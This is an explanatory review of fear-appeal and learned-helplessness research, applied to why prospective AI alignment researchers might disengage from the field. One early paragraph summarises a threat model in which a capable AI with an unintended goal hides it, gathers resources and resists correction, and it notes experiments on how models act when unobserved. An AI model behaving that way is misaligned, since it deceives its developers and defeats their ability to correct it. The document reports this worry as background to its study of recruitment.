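# Fear appeals, perceived efficacy and disengagement among prospective AI alignment researchers

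## The prediction and the people it is about

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will face if they ignore its advice. Health authorities have used fear appeals against smoking, drink-driving and AIDS, and psychologists have tested them since the 1950s. Much of the resulting theory tries to explain why some people who hear a frightening warning do nothing, or turn against whoever gave it. Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers put forward in 1975, and the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992, both explain these reactions by what people believe about the remedy. Research on learned helplessness, which began in the 1960s with experiments on dogs, instead explains passivity by the experience of harm that one cannot control.

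These theories are relevant to the small group of people with the skills to do technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. These people hear an unusually severe warning that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Those who give the warning often add that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

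The prediction is that people who believe a danger is grave and likely to reach them, but that nothing they can do will reduce it, will stop trying to control the danger and try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the warning. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) imagines someone at risk of skin cancer who has no faith in any protection and concludes: "I'm just not going to think about skin cancer, it scares me too much." Someone who faces the same risk but trusts sunscreen puts some on. On Witte's account, the perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and their confidence in the remedy determines whether they act on the danger or on the fear. An able programmer who accepts the case for AI risk but sees no useful contribution to make should therefore disengage from the subject, and the more frightening they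 find the case, the more they should disengage.

Most applications of the model concern health habits, but *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* used it to study whether staff would report for duty in an outbreak. Changing careers is a much larger commitment than changing a health habit or reporting for duty.

### Basic terms

Worthington's textbook chapter in *Fear Appeals* uses a notice to students as an example of a fear appeal. The notice warns that falls on snow and ice kill and injure people every year, including on university campuses, and urges students to wear ice cleats, which are spiked grips for shoes. Perceived threat combines *severity*, which is how bad a student thinks a fall would be, with *susceptibility*, which is how likely she thinks she is to fall. A student in Florida may agree that falls on ice can be deadly but feel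 no personal risk, while a student in Alaska perceives both severity and susceptibility.

*Response efficacy* is the belief that cleats prevent falls. *Self-efficacy* is the student's belief that she can get a pair and use them. She can easily hold one belief without the other. *Response cost* is the money and bother the cleats involve, including the minute it takes to put them on and how they look. Worthington counts affordability as part of self-efficacy, but protection motivation theorists treat cost separately. The separation is useful for careers because a software engineer may be sure she could retrain and still be unwilling to give up two years' salary. *Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the danger. No student can clear a campus of ice alone, but the students together might get the university to grit the paths. Nobody expects to solve alignment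 alone either, so a researcher could think her own contribution tiny and still expect the field to succeed.

What a message says about the remedy matters, as do people's existing beliefs. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) distinguish messages that praise the remedy, messages that leave out its merits and messages that cast doubt on it. A tetanus leaflet that calls vaccination the single most effective protection gives positive efficacy information. In one experiment they cite, researchers instead told participants that breast self-examination was hard to do and less effective at detecting cancer. Experimenters have generally treated silence and discouragement as the same, although people who hear nothing about a remedy can rely on their own experience of it. Recruiters for alignment research usually say something about its merits as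 a remedy.

### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Suppose that 100 students read the notice about cleats, another 100 read a notice about library hours, and all of them rate from 1 to 7 how firmly they intend to wear cleats. The cleats group averages 4.6 and the library group 4.0. Whether that 0.6-point difference is large depends on how much students' ratings vary anyway. The standard deviation measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance between a student's rating and the average. If it is 2 points, the effect size *d* is 0.6 divided by 2, or 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the result comparable with that of a sunscreen study that used a different scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that about 62 per cent of the cleats group score above the library group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

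Another 200 students would give a somewhat different estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, here about 0.02 to 0.58. If the experimenters repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. With only 50 students in each group, the same averages would give an interval from about −0.09 to 0.69. That range includes zero, so the experimenters could not rule out that the notice has no effect. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would narrow to between 0.21 and 0.39.

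A positive *d* conventionally means that people moved towards the advice, and a negative *d* means that the message backfired. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found an average *d* of 0.29, almost exactly the size of the invented effect of the cleats notice. They also distinguish two hypotheses about efficacy. On the strong hypothesis, a fear appeal without any assurance about the remedy backfires, so *d* is negative. On the weak hypothesis, it only works less well, so *d* is smaller or zero. Because *d* describes group averages, it can be positive even if some people in the audience back away, and the prediction is about those people.

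### What alignment researchers do, and how the field recruits them

Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a system can end up with a goal they never intended. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a system trained to win a simple racing game. During training, a coin always lay along the route. When the coin was later placed off the shortest route, the system kept veering towards it and sometimes lost the race. The worry is that a far more capable system with an unintended long-term goal would hide that goal, gather resources and resist correction.

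Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent this. Some run experiments on existing models, testing how a model behaves when it seems to be unobserved or examining its internal workings for signs of what drives its behaviour. Others work on oversight, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge an answer she could not have checked alone. A smaller number prove theorems about systems that do not exist yet. People in the field often speak of "technical AI safety", a somewhat wider label that also includes security and monitoring.

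The threat half of the recruiting message is very strong. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 and argues that it could cause human extinction, though it acknowledges that estimates of the risk vary enormously. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers in 2021 for the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent.

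The efficacy half is mixed. The article points to promising lines of research, but it also reports that most respondents in a 2023 survey of AI researchers thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, and that some people think progress is virtually impossible unless all AI development stops. For readers who accept the danger but doubt the remedy, it adds that, given the stakes, many more people should work on the problem "even if you think the chance of success is low". An older career guide, 80,000 Hours' *New career review AI safety technical research*, calls the problem "moderately tractable, though we're highly uncertain", which bears on response efficacy, and warns that the jobs can be very hard to get, which bears on self-efficacy.

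Recruiters have a reason besides honesty to talk like this. A health campaigner can promise a vaccine that works, but the case for entering alignment rests on the problem being unsolved and short of people. A recruiter who called it easy would remove much of the reason to join. The case is also an expected-value argument, in which a small chance of preventing an enormous loss can justify a career. Someone persuaded by it may start work with very little confidence of success, contrary to the models' predictions about frightened people.

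Opinion inside the field has also moved. In early 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Other researchers told the publication that the hardest part, overseeing systems more capable than people, remained untouched, so newcomers have to choose between conflicting expert views.

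### The route into the field

A prospective researcher is someone with relevant skills who is considering, training for or applying to technical alignment work. The usual route starts with reading and videos, then leads through an introductory course and a fellowship to a job or a research grant. Reading guides are plentiful; 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists 67 resources. The best-known courses include those of BlueDot, a training organisation that uses them to find talented people. On the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course, BlueDot promises introductions to hiring managers and small grants for participants who are ready to build something. A fellowship is a mentored research placement, often paid, and according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) it has become the default way into the field.

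People leave this route at every stage. Roman describes these "leaks" in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) and acknowledges that some are speculation. He writes that most people never hear about the risks, and most of those who do never think seriously about them. Some become interested but aren't pointed to a next step, or give up when they run into the jargon of the online forums. Others learn a good deal about the subject but never consider it as a job, often because they know nobody who does it.

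Those who go further have to learn programming, some mathematics and the basics of machine learning. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptional people make the switch in under a year, but warns that it can take several years. They then apply for fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Roman thinks that a good number of those who are rejected are discouraged enough to stop applying. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* describes its writer's six months of "floundering", with one unsuccessful fellowship application after another. Some people who do get a fellowship go from one to the next because they cannot find a job.

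Rejection makes the prediction harder to test because applicants may leave the field afterwards for different reasons that look the same from outside. Rejection may lower an applicant's self-efficacy, in which case her departure fits the models. But she may also leave with her confidence intact, because she was turned down and needs an income.

Inaction can also be mistaken for a response to fear. A mid-career grantmaker who commented on Roman's post had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years but did nothing about it until a LinkedIn job advertisement prompted an application. The application failed, but a former classmate sent some links, and the grantmaker went on to complete a BlueDot course. Nothing in the account suggests that fear caused the years of inaction.

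### Four outcomes that look alike

A prospective alignment researcher who shows no enthusiasm may never have engaged with the subject, may have engaged with it and then begun to avoid it, may have moved to other work on the same danger, or may be working in the field but unhappy. Only the first two cases can count as avoidance in the models' sense, and the first counts only under a certain condition.

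The prediction applies only to people who took the threat seriously. Witte gives radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, as an example of a threat that people did not take seriously. In 1988 American health officials urged some 80 million households to test for it. Tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. Witte classes this as no response, because there was no fear to control. A computer scientist who hears the argument about AI, finds it far-fetched and goes back to her work falls into the same category.

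The central case is someone who reads about AI risk for a month, becomes frightened, and then avoids the subject, no longer opening the articles and changing the topic when friends raise it. Fear control can also mean calling the warning overblown or resenting it as manipulation. These reactions are hard to observe. Witte remarks that people who are defensively avoiding a threat will not know that they are, and she checked her questionnaire measures against memory tests and lists of the thoughts that people reported. Self-reports from people who left the field may therefore miss defensive avoidance.

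Moving to other work on the same danger is a form of danger control, even when despair about research prompts it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on alignment for about two decades. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications had become its top focus. Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined its communications team, explained that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. The distinction between danger control and fear control is not always clear, since Witte treats angry protest by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as fear control and might classify a campaign against AI companies the same way. Some researchers also leave because they have become less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had quit his safety job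 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work; he expects current methods to be enough.

Finally, some people stay in the field while distressed. A researcher who sleeps badly and thinks about extinction at weekends, but still runs her experiments, is afraid and is still controlling the danger. If a survey finds widespread distress among people like her, that is evidence of the work's emotional toll, but it does not show that fear drives people out.

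## How protection motivation theory and the extended parallel process model work

### Early fear studies and Leventhal's two responses

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students one of three versions of an illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, ranging from mild to alarming. Students who heard the mildest version reported following the advice most. Janis and Feshbach concluded that the alarming version had made people defensive. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they identified: people stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker and rejected the arguments, or warded off the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat.

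Janis and his colleagues treated fear as an unpleasant state that people want to end, either by taking advice that reassures them or, if they are still frightened afterwards, by avoiding the subject. This reasoning led to the curvilinear hypothesis that persuasion rises with fear up to a moderate level and then falls. The rival linear hypothesis is that a more frightening message always persuades more.

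The curvilinear hypothesis was hard to test because nobody could say in advance how much fear was too much. Whether the stronger of two messages worked better or worse, the result could fit the hypothesis, since both messages might lie on the rising part of the curve or both on the falling part. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that a message described as moderate in one study may count as mild in another, so a fair test needs at least three levels of fear within the same study.

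Howard Leventhal proposed in 1970 that people respond separately to a danger and to their own fear. Someone who finds a lump may book a medical appointment to deal with the danger and have several drinks to deal with the fear. Leventhal called these responses danger control and fear control, and his account the parallel process model. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), he separated emotion from belief because changes in behaviour seemed to be associated with beliefs about a disease but not with emotional arousal. The model could therefore explain how a message might terrify people without changing what they did, but it did not specify when one response would prevail over the other.

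### Protection motivation theory

Earlier experimenters often made the whole message more or less alarming, so when their results conflicted, it was hard to tell which component was responsible. In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975), Rogers concentrated on beliefs and separated three components: how noxious the event is, how probable it is and how well the recommended response works. The audience judges each one, and these judgements of severity, susceptibility and response efficacy together produce what Rogers called protection motivation, which experimenters usually measure as the intention to follow the advice.

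Protection motivation theory is a special case of expectancy-value theory, in which motivation depends on how much people value an outcome and how strongly they expect their action to bring it about. Expectancy-value theorists usually multiply these quantities, and in 1975 Rogers likewise multiplied a threat's perceived severity, its perceived likelihood and the perceived effectiveness of the protective action. Suppose a smoker rates the severity of lung cancer at 0.9, her chance of getting it at 0.5 and the protection she would gain by quitting at 0.8, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The product is 0.36. If she thinks quitting would make no difference, the last rating is 0 and so is the product, however severe she considers the disease.

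Multiplying severity, likelihood and efficacy fits the common-sense idea that nobody takes precautions against an event that is harmless, impossible or beyond anyone's control. It also implies that a more frightening message will have a large effect on a smoker who believes the remedy works and hardly any effect on one who doesn't.

Experiments gave the multiplicative rule little support, and in the 1983 version of the theory Rogers added severity and susceptibility together. He also brought in three new considerations. Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* explains that self-efficacy came from separate research that had found it closely tied to behaviour change, while rewards and costs reflected the theory's emphasis on rational decisions. The revised theory describes two appraisals:

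- Threat appraisal = severity + susceptibility − rewards of the present course
- Coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − response cost

For the smoker, the rewards include the pleasure of a cigarette and the company of other smokers. These reduce the threat appraisal because they are reasons to keep smoking. The costs of quitting, which include withdrawal symptoms, reduce the coping appraisal. Two smokers can therefore hold the same beliefs about lung cancer and still differ in their motivation to quit, because one enjoys smoking more or expects worse withdrawal.

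Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, tested the combined theory on 153 undergraduate smokers. The students read invented essays that differed in their claims about how likely and how serious the health consequences of smoking were, how much quitting would help, and how able smokers were to control the habit. Self-efficacy was the strongest predictor of intentions. According to the National Cancer Institute's review, Maddux and Rogers described the combined effect of susceptibility and the two kinds of efficacy as "sub-additive", meaning that it was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

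A later experiment supported an additive rule more clearly. Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, told 89 undergraduates about a hypothetical danger and asked whether they would adopt a coping response. The experiment varied the danger's noxiousness, its probability and the efficacy of the response. An additive rule fitted the results well, while the multiplicative rule failed.

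Pure addition implies, implausibly, that a smoker who believes that cigarettes are deadly and that quitting is useless would still be somewhat motivated to quit, because her high threat score would count on its own. Rogers had avoided this in 1983 by keeping an interaction between the two appraisals, so that the effect of the total threat depended on the coping appraisal. The 1985 result fits poorly with that version too, since the students' judgements of efficacy also simply added to the other factors.

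The case against multiplication is weaker than it looks, because an interaction is hard to detect. Suppose motivation is the product of severity and susceptibility. If susceptibility is 0.5, raising severity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the product by 0.20. If susceptibility is 0.9, the same change increases it by 0.36. To show that people multiply, an experimenter has to detect the 0.16 difference between those gains, which is smaller than either gain and harder to estimate. The psychologist Neil Weinstein found the multiplicative pattern, but only when people put the likelihood of harm below even odds. He warned that it would be hard to detect in a between-group comparison with fewer than 400 participants. The National Cancer Institute review that discusses his work concludes that how the judgements combine is still an open question.

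Fear plays a minor part in the revised theory. It can increase motivation indirectly by making a danger seem worse or more likely, but it doesn't directly cause people to follow or reject the advice.

### The extended parallel process model

Witte thought existing theories were better at explaining why fear appeals succeed than why they fail. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) set out to explain the failures, make fear a central variable again and specify how threat and efficacy work together. The resulting model combines Janis's defensive reactions, Leventhal's two responses and Rogers's judgements about threat and efficacy.

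In this model, a person who receives a warning first judges the threat. If she considers it trivial or irrelevant to her, she goes no further, as happened with radon. If the threat seems serious and likely enough, she becomes afraid, then judges whether the remedy works and whether she can use it. If she is confident of both, she changes her attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If she isn't, her fear grows and fear control takes over.

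In Leventhal's model, people can try to control the danger and their fear at the same time, but in Witte's the two responses compete. Witte observes that a person who is busy denying the threat of AIDS is not asking a partner to use condoms. A person who finds a lump, books an appointment and gets drunk fits Leventhal's model easily but is harder to fit into Witte's, because one response should dominate.

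The switch comes at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. If people read a series of increasingly alarming leaflets about the same disease, those with great confidence in the remedy never reach this point, so each leaflet makes them more willing to act. Those with almost no confidence reach it immediately, and each leaflet makes them more defensive. Those with moderate confidence respond well to the milder leaflets, but beyond a certain level of threat the danger seems insurmountable and they give up. Their response rises and then falls, as Janis had proposed for everyone. Witte's model limits this curvilinear hypothesis to people with moderate perceived efficacy and explains why their response falls.

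The model also suggests why reassurance can fail. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, European authorities told the public that their own countries' reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near the French nuclear power stations at Chinon and Civaux. Only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened, and 43 per cent wanted to know about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure. In Witte's terms, the authorities tried to lower the perceived threat when most people wanted efficacy information.

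### A worked example

Witte and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale, to compare threat and efficacy. The Communication Initiative's *Use of Fear Appeals in Public Health Campaigns and in Patient/Provider Encounters* reproduces its 12 statements, with blanks for the threat and the recommended response. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six statements measure efficacy and six measure threat, so each total ranges from 6 to 30. Subtracting the threat total from the efficacy total gives what Witte calls the critical value or discriminating value.

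Suppose two smokers, Ana and Ben, read the same leaflet, which warns that smoking causes lung cancer and urges them to quit. Their invented answers might look like this:

| Statement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quitting is effective in preventing lung cancer | 5 | 3 |
| Quitting works in preventing lung cancer | 5 | 3 |
| If I quit, I am less likely to get lung cancer | 5 | 4 |
| I am able to quit | 4 | 2 |
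| I am capable of quitting | 4 | 2 |
| I can easily quit | 3 | 1 |
| **Efficacy total** | **26** | **15** |
| Lung cancer is severe | 5 | 5 |
| Lung cancer has serious negative consequences | 5 | 5 |
| Lung cancer is extremely harmful | 5 | 5 |
| It is possible that I will get lung cancer | 3 | 3 |
| I am at risk of getting lung cancer | 3 | 3 |
| It is likely that I will get lung cancer | 3 | 3 |
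| **Threat total** | **24** | **24** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **+2** | **−9** |

Ana and Ben agree about the danger. Ana's score is positive, so the model predicts danger control, meaning that she will plan to quit. Ben's is negative, so it predicts fear control, and he might put the leaflet away or tell himself that the figures are exaggerated. Witte would give Ana more messages about both the threat and the remedy, but would give Ben only help with quitting because he is already too frightened.

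Ana is close to the critical point. If a second leaflet raised her threat total to 25 without affecting her efficacy, the model would predict a stronger effort to quit, because threat determines how strongly people respond. If it raised the total to 27, the model would predict avoidance instead. The sign of the score therefore indicates which response to expect, but its size doesn't indicate how hard Ana will try.

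Witte tested the method on students who had read messages about AIDS. In a study of 40 students, those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms (5.06 against 4.24) and reported less defensive avoidance (1.77 against 2.36). In a larger study of 146 students, the positive group again had more favourable attitudes, but almost the same intentions to use condoms as the others (5.68 against 5.64). Six weeks later the positive group reported slightly more condom use, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Witte described the studies as preliminary and the score as only a rough way of dividing an audience.

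In these studies Witte standardised the totals first, so each student's score reflected how far it was above or below the sample average. This makes the two scales comparable, but it also makes the average difference between them zero, so a fairly even split is likely whatever the audience is like. The larger study put 78 students in the danger-control group and 67 in the fear-control group, but we can't tell from that split how many were really controlling their fear.

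Subtracting the raw totals, as in the table, creates a different problem because it assumes that one point of efficacy cancels one point of threat, and almost everyone gives a deadly disease the maximum score for severity. Ana has 15 points of threat before she has considered her own risk. Witte had this problem with AIDS. Nearly all the students in the pilot work rated it as extremely serious, so Witte replaced the severity ratings with a ranking of AIDS against other gruesome ways to die, such as drowning and being buried alive.

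In *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*, Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014) gave an adapted version of the scale to 121 Aboriginal smokers. Of these, 84 per cent had negative scores, which should have meant that most were in fear control and had little intention of quitting. Yet 62 per cent of those with negative scores had a high intention to quit, and negative scores were associated with higher intention overall. The researchers attribute this to a generally high level of perceived threat compared with efficacy.

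When the same smokers were divided into high and low groups on each measure, the results fit the model better, though not entirely. Smokers with high threat and high efficacy were the most likely to intend to quit. The model predicts that those with high threat and low efficacy will avoid the subject, but they were not especially likely to do so, and many had banned smoking in their homes. Avoidance and denial were unusually common only among smokers with low threat and low efficacy, where 15 of 19 scored high on them. "Low" meant below the middle of an already worried sample, so these smokers may still have been afraid.

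Such surveys also can't establish which came first. The National Cancer Institute's review notes that people who attend bowel-cancer screening may reasonably regard the disease as less severe, since screening catches it earlier, when it is more treatable. Because this precaution lowers their threat score, a positive score could be a result of danger control instead of its cause.

### High threat with low efficacy

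Protection motivation theory and Witte's model make the same prediction about Ana, who sees a serious threat and trusts the remedy, but different predictions about Ben. In Rogers's theory, Ben has little reason to quit because his coping appraisal is low, and a more frightening leaflet would add little or nothing to his motivation. In Witte's model, the same leaflet would give him a stronger motive to protect himself from the fear, which should make him more avoidant or hostile.

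*Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* distinguishes the two theories by the motives they propose. Rogers's theory has a single protection motivation, which can be strong or weak, whereas Witte's adds a separate defensive motivation that leads people to reject the message. Accounts of Rogers's theory vary, however. According to *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, it allows that people may react adversely if either appraisal is unfavourable. Even on that reading, Witte's theory explains more fully how the adverse reaction arises.

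Both theories predict that Ben will not intend to quit, so asking him only about his intentions would do little to distinguish them. An experimenter would need to show messages of different strengths to smokers with low efficacy, and measure their fear and avoidance as well as their intentions. The results would favour Rogers if stronger messages left avoidance unchanged, and Witte if fear and avoidance rose together while intentions fell. Most fear appeal experiments compare how far messages persuade people, so they test the two theories less directly than their number suggests.

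### Criticisms and replies

The best-known critique of Witte's model, a 2012 review by Lucy Popova, found that researchers had not tested some of its twelve propositions and that none of the others had unequivocal support. Popova also objected that researchers measured the model's concepts inconsistently. Most strikingly, studies often fail to measure fear itself, even though Witte's 1992 paper was titled "Putting the fear back into fear appeals." Tannenbaum and colleagues, who cite Popova on this point, found that only 71 of the 248 studies in their meta-analysis had measured fear directly. Those studies generally did so to check that the message was frightening, not to test whether fear led to the outcome. An experiment can therefore show that a message failed without showing that fear was the reason.

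*Fear appeals and persuasion*, a review by Maloney, Lapinski and Witte, takes a more favourable view of the extended parallel process model. It covers how well research findings matched the model's predictions and how researchers had extended it. The model's central proposition about the role of fear may be true, but it is untested. Successful predictions about persuasion do not make up for that lack of evidence, because Rogers's protection motivation theory makes many of the same predictions without fear control.

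Another objection is that the critical point, where threat begins to outweigh efficacy, is hard to locate in advance. Witte also gives no number for the threshold a threat must reach before people consider the remedy at all. If a frightening message works, a defender can say that the audience was below the critical point, and if it fails, that the audience was above it. The same freedom weakened the curvilinear hypothesis. Witte replies that the critical point probably varies with the topic, the population and the individual, and that the scale offers a way to estimate it before a message goes out.

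The scale only partly answers the objection. Gould and colleagues report that Popova criticised the difference score for ignoring the levels of threat and efficacy. A person with an efficacy total of 8 and a threat total of 7 scores +1, and so does a person with totals of 29 and 28. Under the model, the first should barely notice the danger and do nothing, while the second should be highly motivated to act. Sorting people by high and low threat and efficacy avoids this mistake, but researchers still have to choose the cutoffs between high and low.

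Fear control is also difficult to distinguish from simple disagreement. Witte (2010), in *Examples of items from Dr. Kim Witte*, measures rejection of a message partly by asking people whether it was exaggerated, distorted, overblown or misleading. A frightened reader in denial would say yes, and so would a calm dermatologist who had noticed wrong figures in a leaflet on skin cancer. Witte also asks whether the message was accurate and well argued, but the two readers might answer those questions the same way.

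Dismissing a message may be a sign of successful danger control. Contrary to prediction, students with positive scores in Witte's larger AIDS study were more inclined to call the message overblown than students with negative scores. Witte suggested that people who already protect themselves may see no need for another warning.

An experiment can reduce this ambiguity by giving everyone the same warning and giving one randomly chosen group convincing information about the remedy as well. Sceptics should be equally common in both groups, so if the group without the information calls the warning exaggerated more often, prior disagreement about the danger can't explain the difference. Fear control is then a plausible explanation, especially if that group is also more afraid. The experimenter still wouldn't know which people were afraid and which had found the message unconvincing.

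Both theories also assume that people have a recommended action to judge. Witte defines a fear appeal as typically containing specific, feasible and easy steps, and the scale cannot be filled in until somebody has named the response. This assumption fits sunscreen and condoms better than AI alignment, where researchers are still looking for a remedy. Witte did consider poorly understood hazards and, using the psychologist Paul Slovic's research on how the public sees risks, placed radioactive waste and DNA technology among the threats that people dread but feel unable to influence. For such hazards, Witte proposed admitting the uncertainty and giving people whatever steps are known to help. Experts could not be certain of every way in which HIV spread, for example, but they could still explain how to reduce the chance of catching it. The advice is sensible, but it requires at least one useful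 step to offer.

People may believe a remedy is effective but consider it someone else's responsibility. Householders who know that their street floods, for example, may leave the defences to the council. Newcastle University describes an extension of Rogers's theory that adds an "ownership appraisal", in which people decide whether they are responsible for acting before they assess their means of coping. Another extension, for action against climate change, adds a sense of moral obligation. In one study, this version explained about 74 per cent of the variation in people's intentions, more than the original theory did. Both additions matter less for personal protection, such as putting on sunscreen.

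A final criticism is that the kind of threat may matter as well as its size. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people want to bolster their self-esteem. Hunt and Shehryar (2022), in *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*, tested messages that threatened arrest, serious injury or death, among participants who reported the same level of fear. Witte's model predicted the response to threats of arrest and injury. Ego involvement, which is roughly how much a person's self-image depends on the behaviour, was a better predictor of the response to threats of death. Someone whose pride rests on a risky habit may defend the habit when reminded that it could kill, even if giving it up would be easy and effective. This is a single experiment, but it implies that confidence in the remedy may predict responses less reliably when the warning is about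 death.

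## What learned-helplessness research found and how the theory was reversed

Learned helplessness, the third explanation of inaction, is passivity that develops after people or animals experience harm they can't control and carries over to situations they can control. Psychologists found it first in dogs and then, in a milder form, in students. Two of its discoverers have since reversed their explanation of its cause.

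### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

The research began by accident at the University of Pennsylvania. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability* that two graduate students had given dogs 64 pairings of a tone with an electric shock, then tried to teach them to escape shocks in a different apparatus. Most of the dogs never learned, although they only had to jump over a barrier.

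Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, gave dogs shocks without the tone. They strapped the dogs into a hammock and shocked their hind feet, and no movement could stop the current. A day later they put each dog in a shuttle box, two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. On each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor and continued until the dog jumped the barrier or the trial timed out. Eight dogs that had received 64 five-second shocks in the hammock failed to escape on 68 of their 80 trials, compared with 16 of 80 for eight dogs that had not been shocked before.

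At first the previously shocked dogs yelped and ran about like the others, but they soon fell silent and waited for the shock to end. They could physically jump, and some crossed the barrier between trials. Unlike in normal dogs, one successful escape did not reliably lead to another.

To test whether the dogs had got used to shocks, Overmier and Seligman made the shuttle-box shock about 40 per cent stronger for another eight dogs, which still failed on 54 of 80 trials. To test whether the dogs had learned to tense their muscles in the hammock in a way that later interfered with jumping, they paralysed dogs with curare during the hammock shocks. After recovering, these dogs failed on 47 trials, compared with 13 for dogs that had received curare without shocks.

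None of the dogs in the hammock could stop the shocks, however, so the passivity might have come from the pain itself. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) separated pain from lack of control by comparing three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escapable group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the yoked group had the same panels, but pressing them did nothing. The third group received no shocks in the hammock.

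Yoking solves a problem with any simpler comparison. A dog that can stop a shock also suffers less of it, so if it later does better than a dog that can't, the reason might be the smaller dose. Seligman and Maier therefore made each shock in the yoked group last as long as the corresponding shock had lasted, on average, in the escapable group. Both groups received about 226 seconds of shock per dog, and the only planned difference was whether pressing the panel worked. A day later, all three groups had ten trials in the shuttle box:

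| Experience in the hammock | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed on 9 or 10 trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Escapable shock | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked, inescapable shock | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock. They defined this belief by comparing two probabilities:

Control = P(shock stops, given the action) − P(shock stops, without the action)

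Suppose a shock stops within five seconds 90 per cent of the time when a dog presses the panel and 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The difference is 60 percentage points, so pressing gives the dog a good deal of control. If the figure is 30 per cent either way, pressing gives it no control. If the same is true of every possible action, the dog has no control over the shock at all. In the language of fear appeals, a dog that has learned this believes that nothing it could do has any response efficacy.

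Such a belief would remove the reason to try. It would also make it harder to learn from a later success, which might be why dogs that jumped once often went back to waiting. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976), a review of the first decade of research, added emotional effects to these motivational and cognitive ones.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on how long the passivity lasted. Overmier and Seligman found that dogs tested 24 hours after the shocks failed on 57 of 80 trials, but dogs tested after 48 hours failed on only 18. Yet when Seligman and Maier retested their six most passive dogs after a week, five failed on every trial. These dogs had already failed in the shuttle box once, the day after they were shocked in the hammock, and Seligman and Maier suggested that a temporary emotional state had become associated with the box.

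### Noise and unsolvable problems

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the dog experiments for 96 students, using a loud tone instead of shocks. One group could stop the tone by pressing a button, another had a button that did nothing, and a third skipped this stage. In the second stage, all the students could stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side, which alternated from trial to trial. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13 per cent for those whose button had worked and 11 per cent for those who had skipped the first stage.

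Hiroto did not match the amount of noise the two groups heard. Students with the useless button heard five seconds per trial and those with a working button heard an average of 1.4 seconds, so the difference in results may partly reflect the amount of noise. Hiroto replied that both groups had rated the noise about equally unpleasant.

The experimenter also told half the students that stopping the tone in the knob task depended on their skill, and told the other half that it was a guessing game. Those who expected a guessing game avoided the tone altogether on an average of 3.2 trials, compared with 6.1 for the others, whatever had happened to them earlier. But they were no more likely to fail to stop the tone once it had started. Being told that the task was a guessing game therefore had some of the effect of uncontrollable noise, but not its main effect, which was failure to escape.

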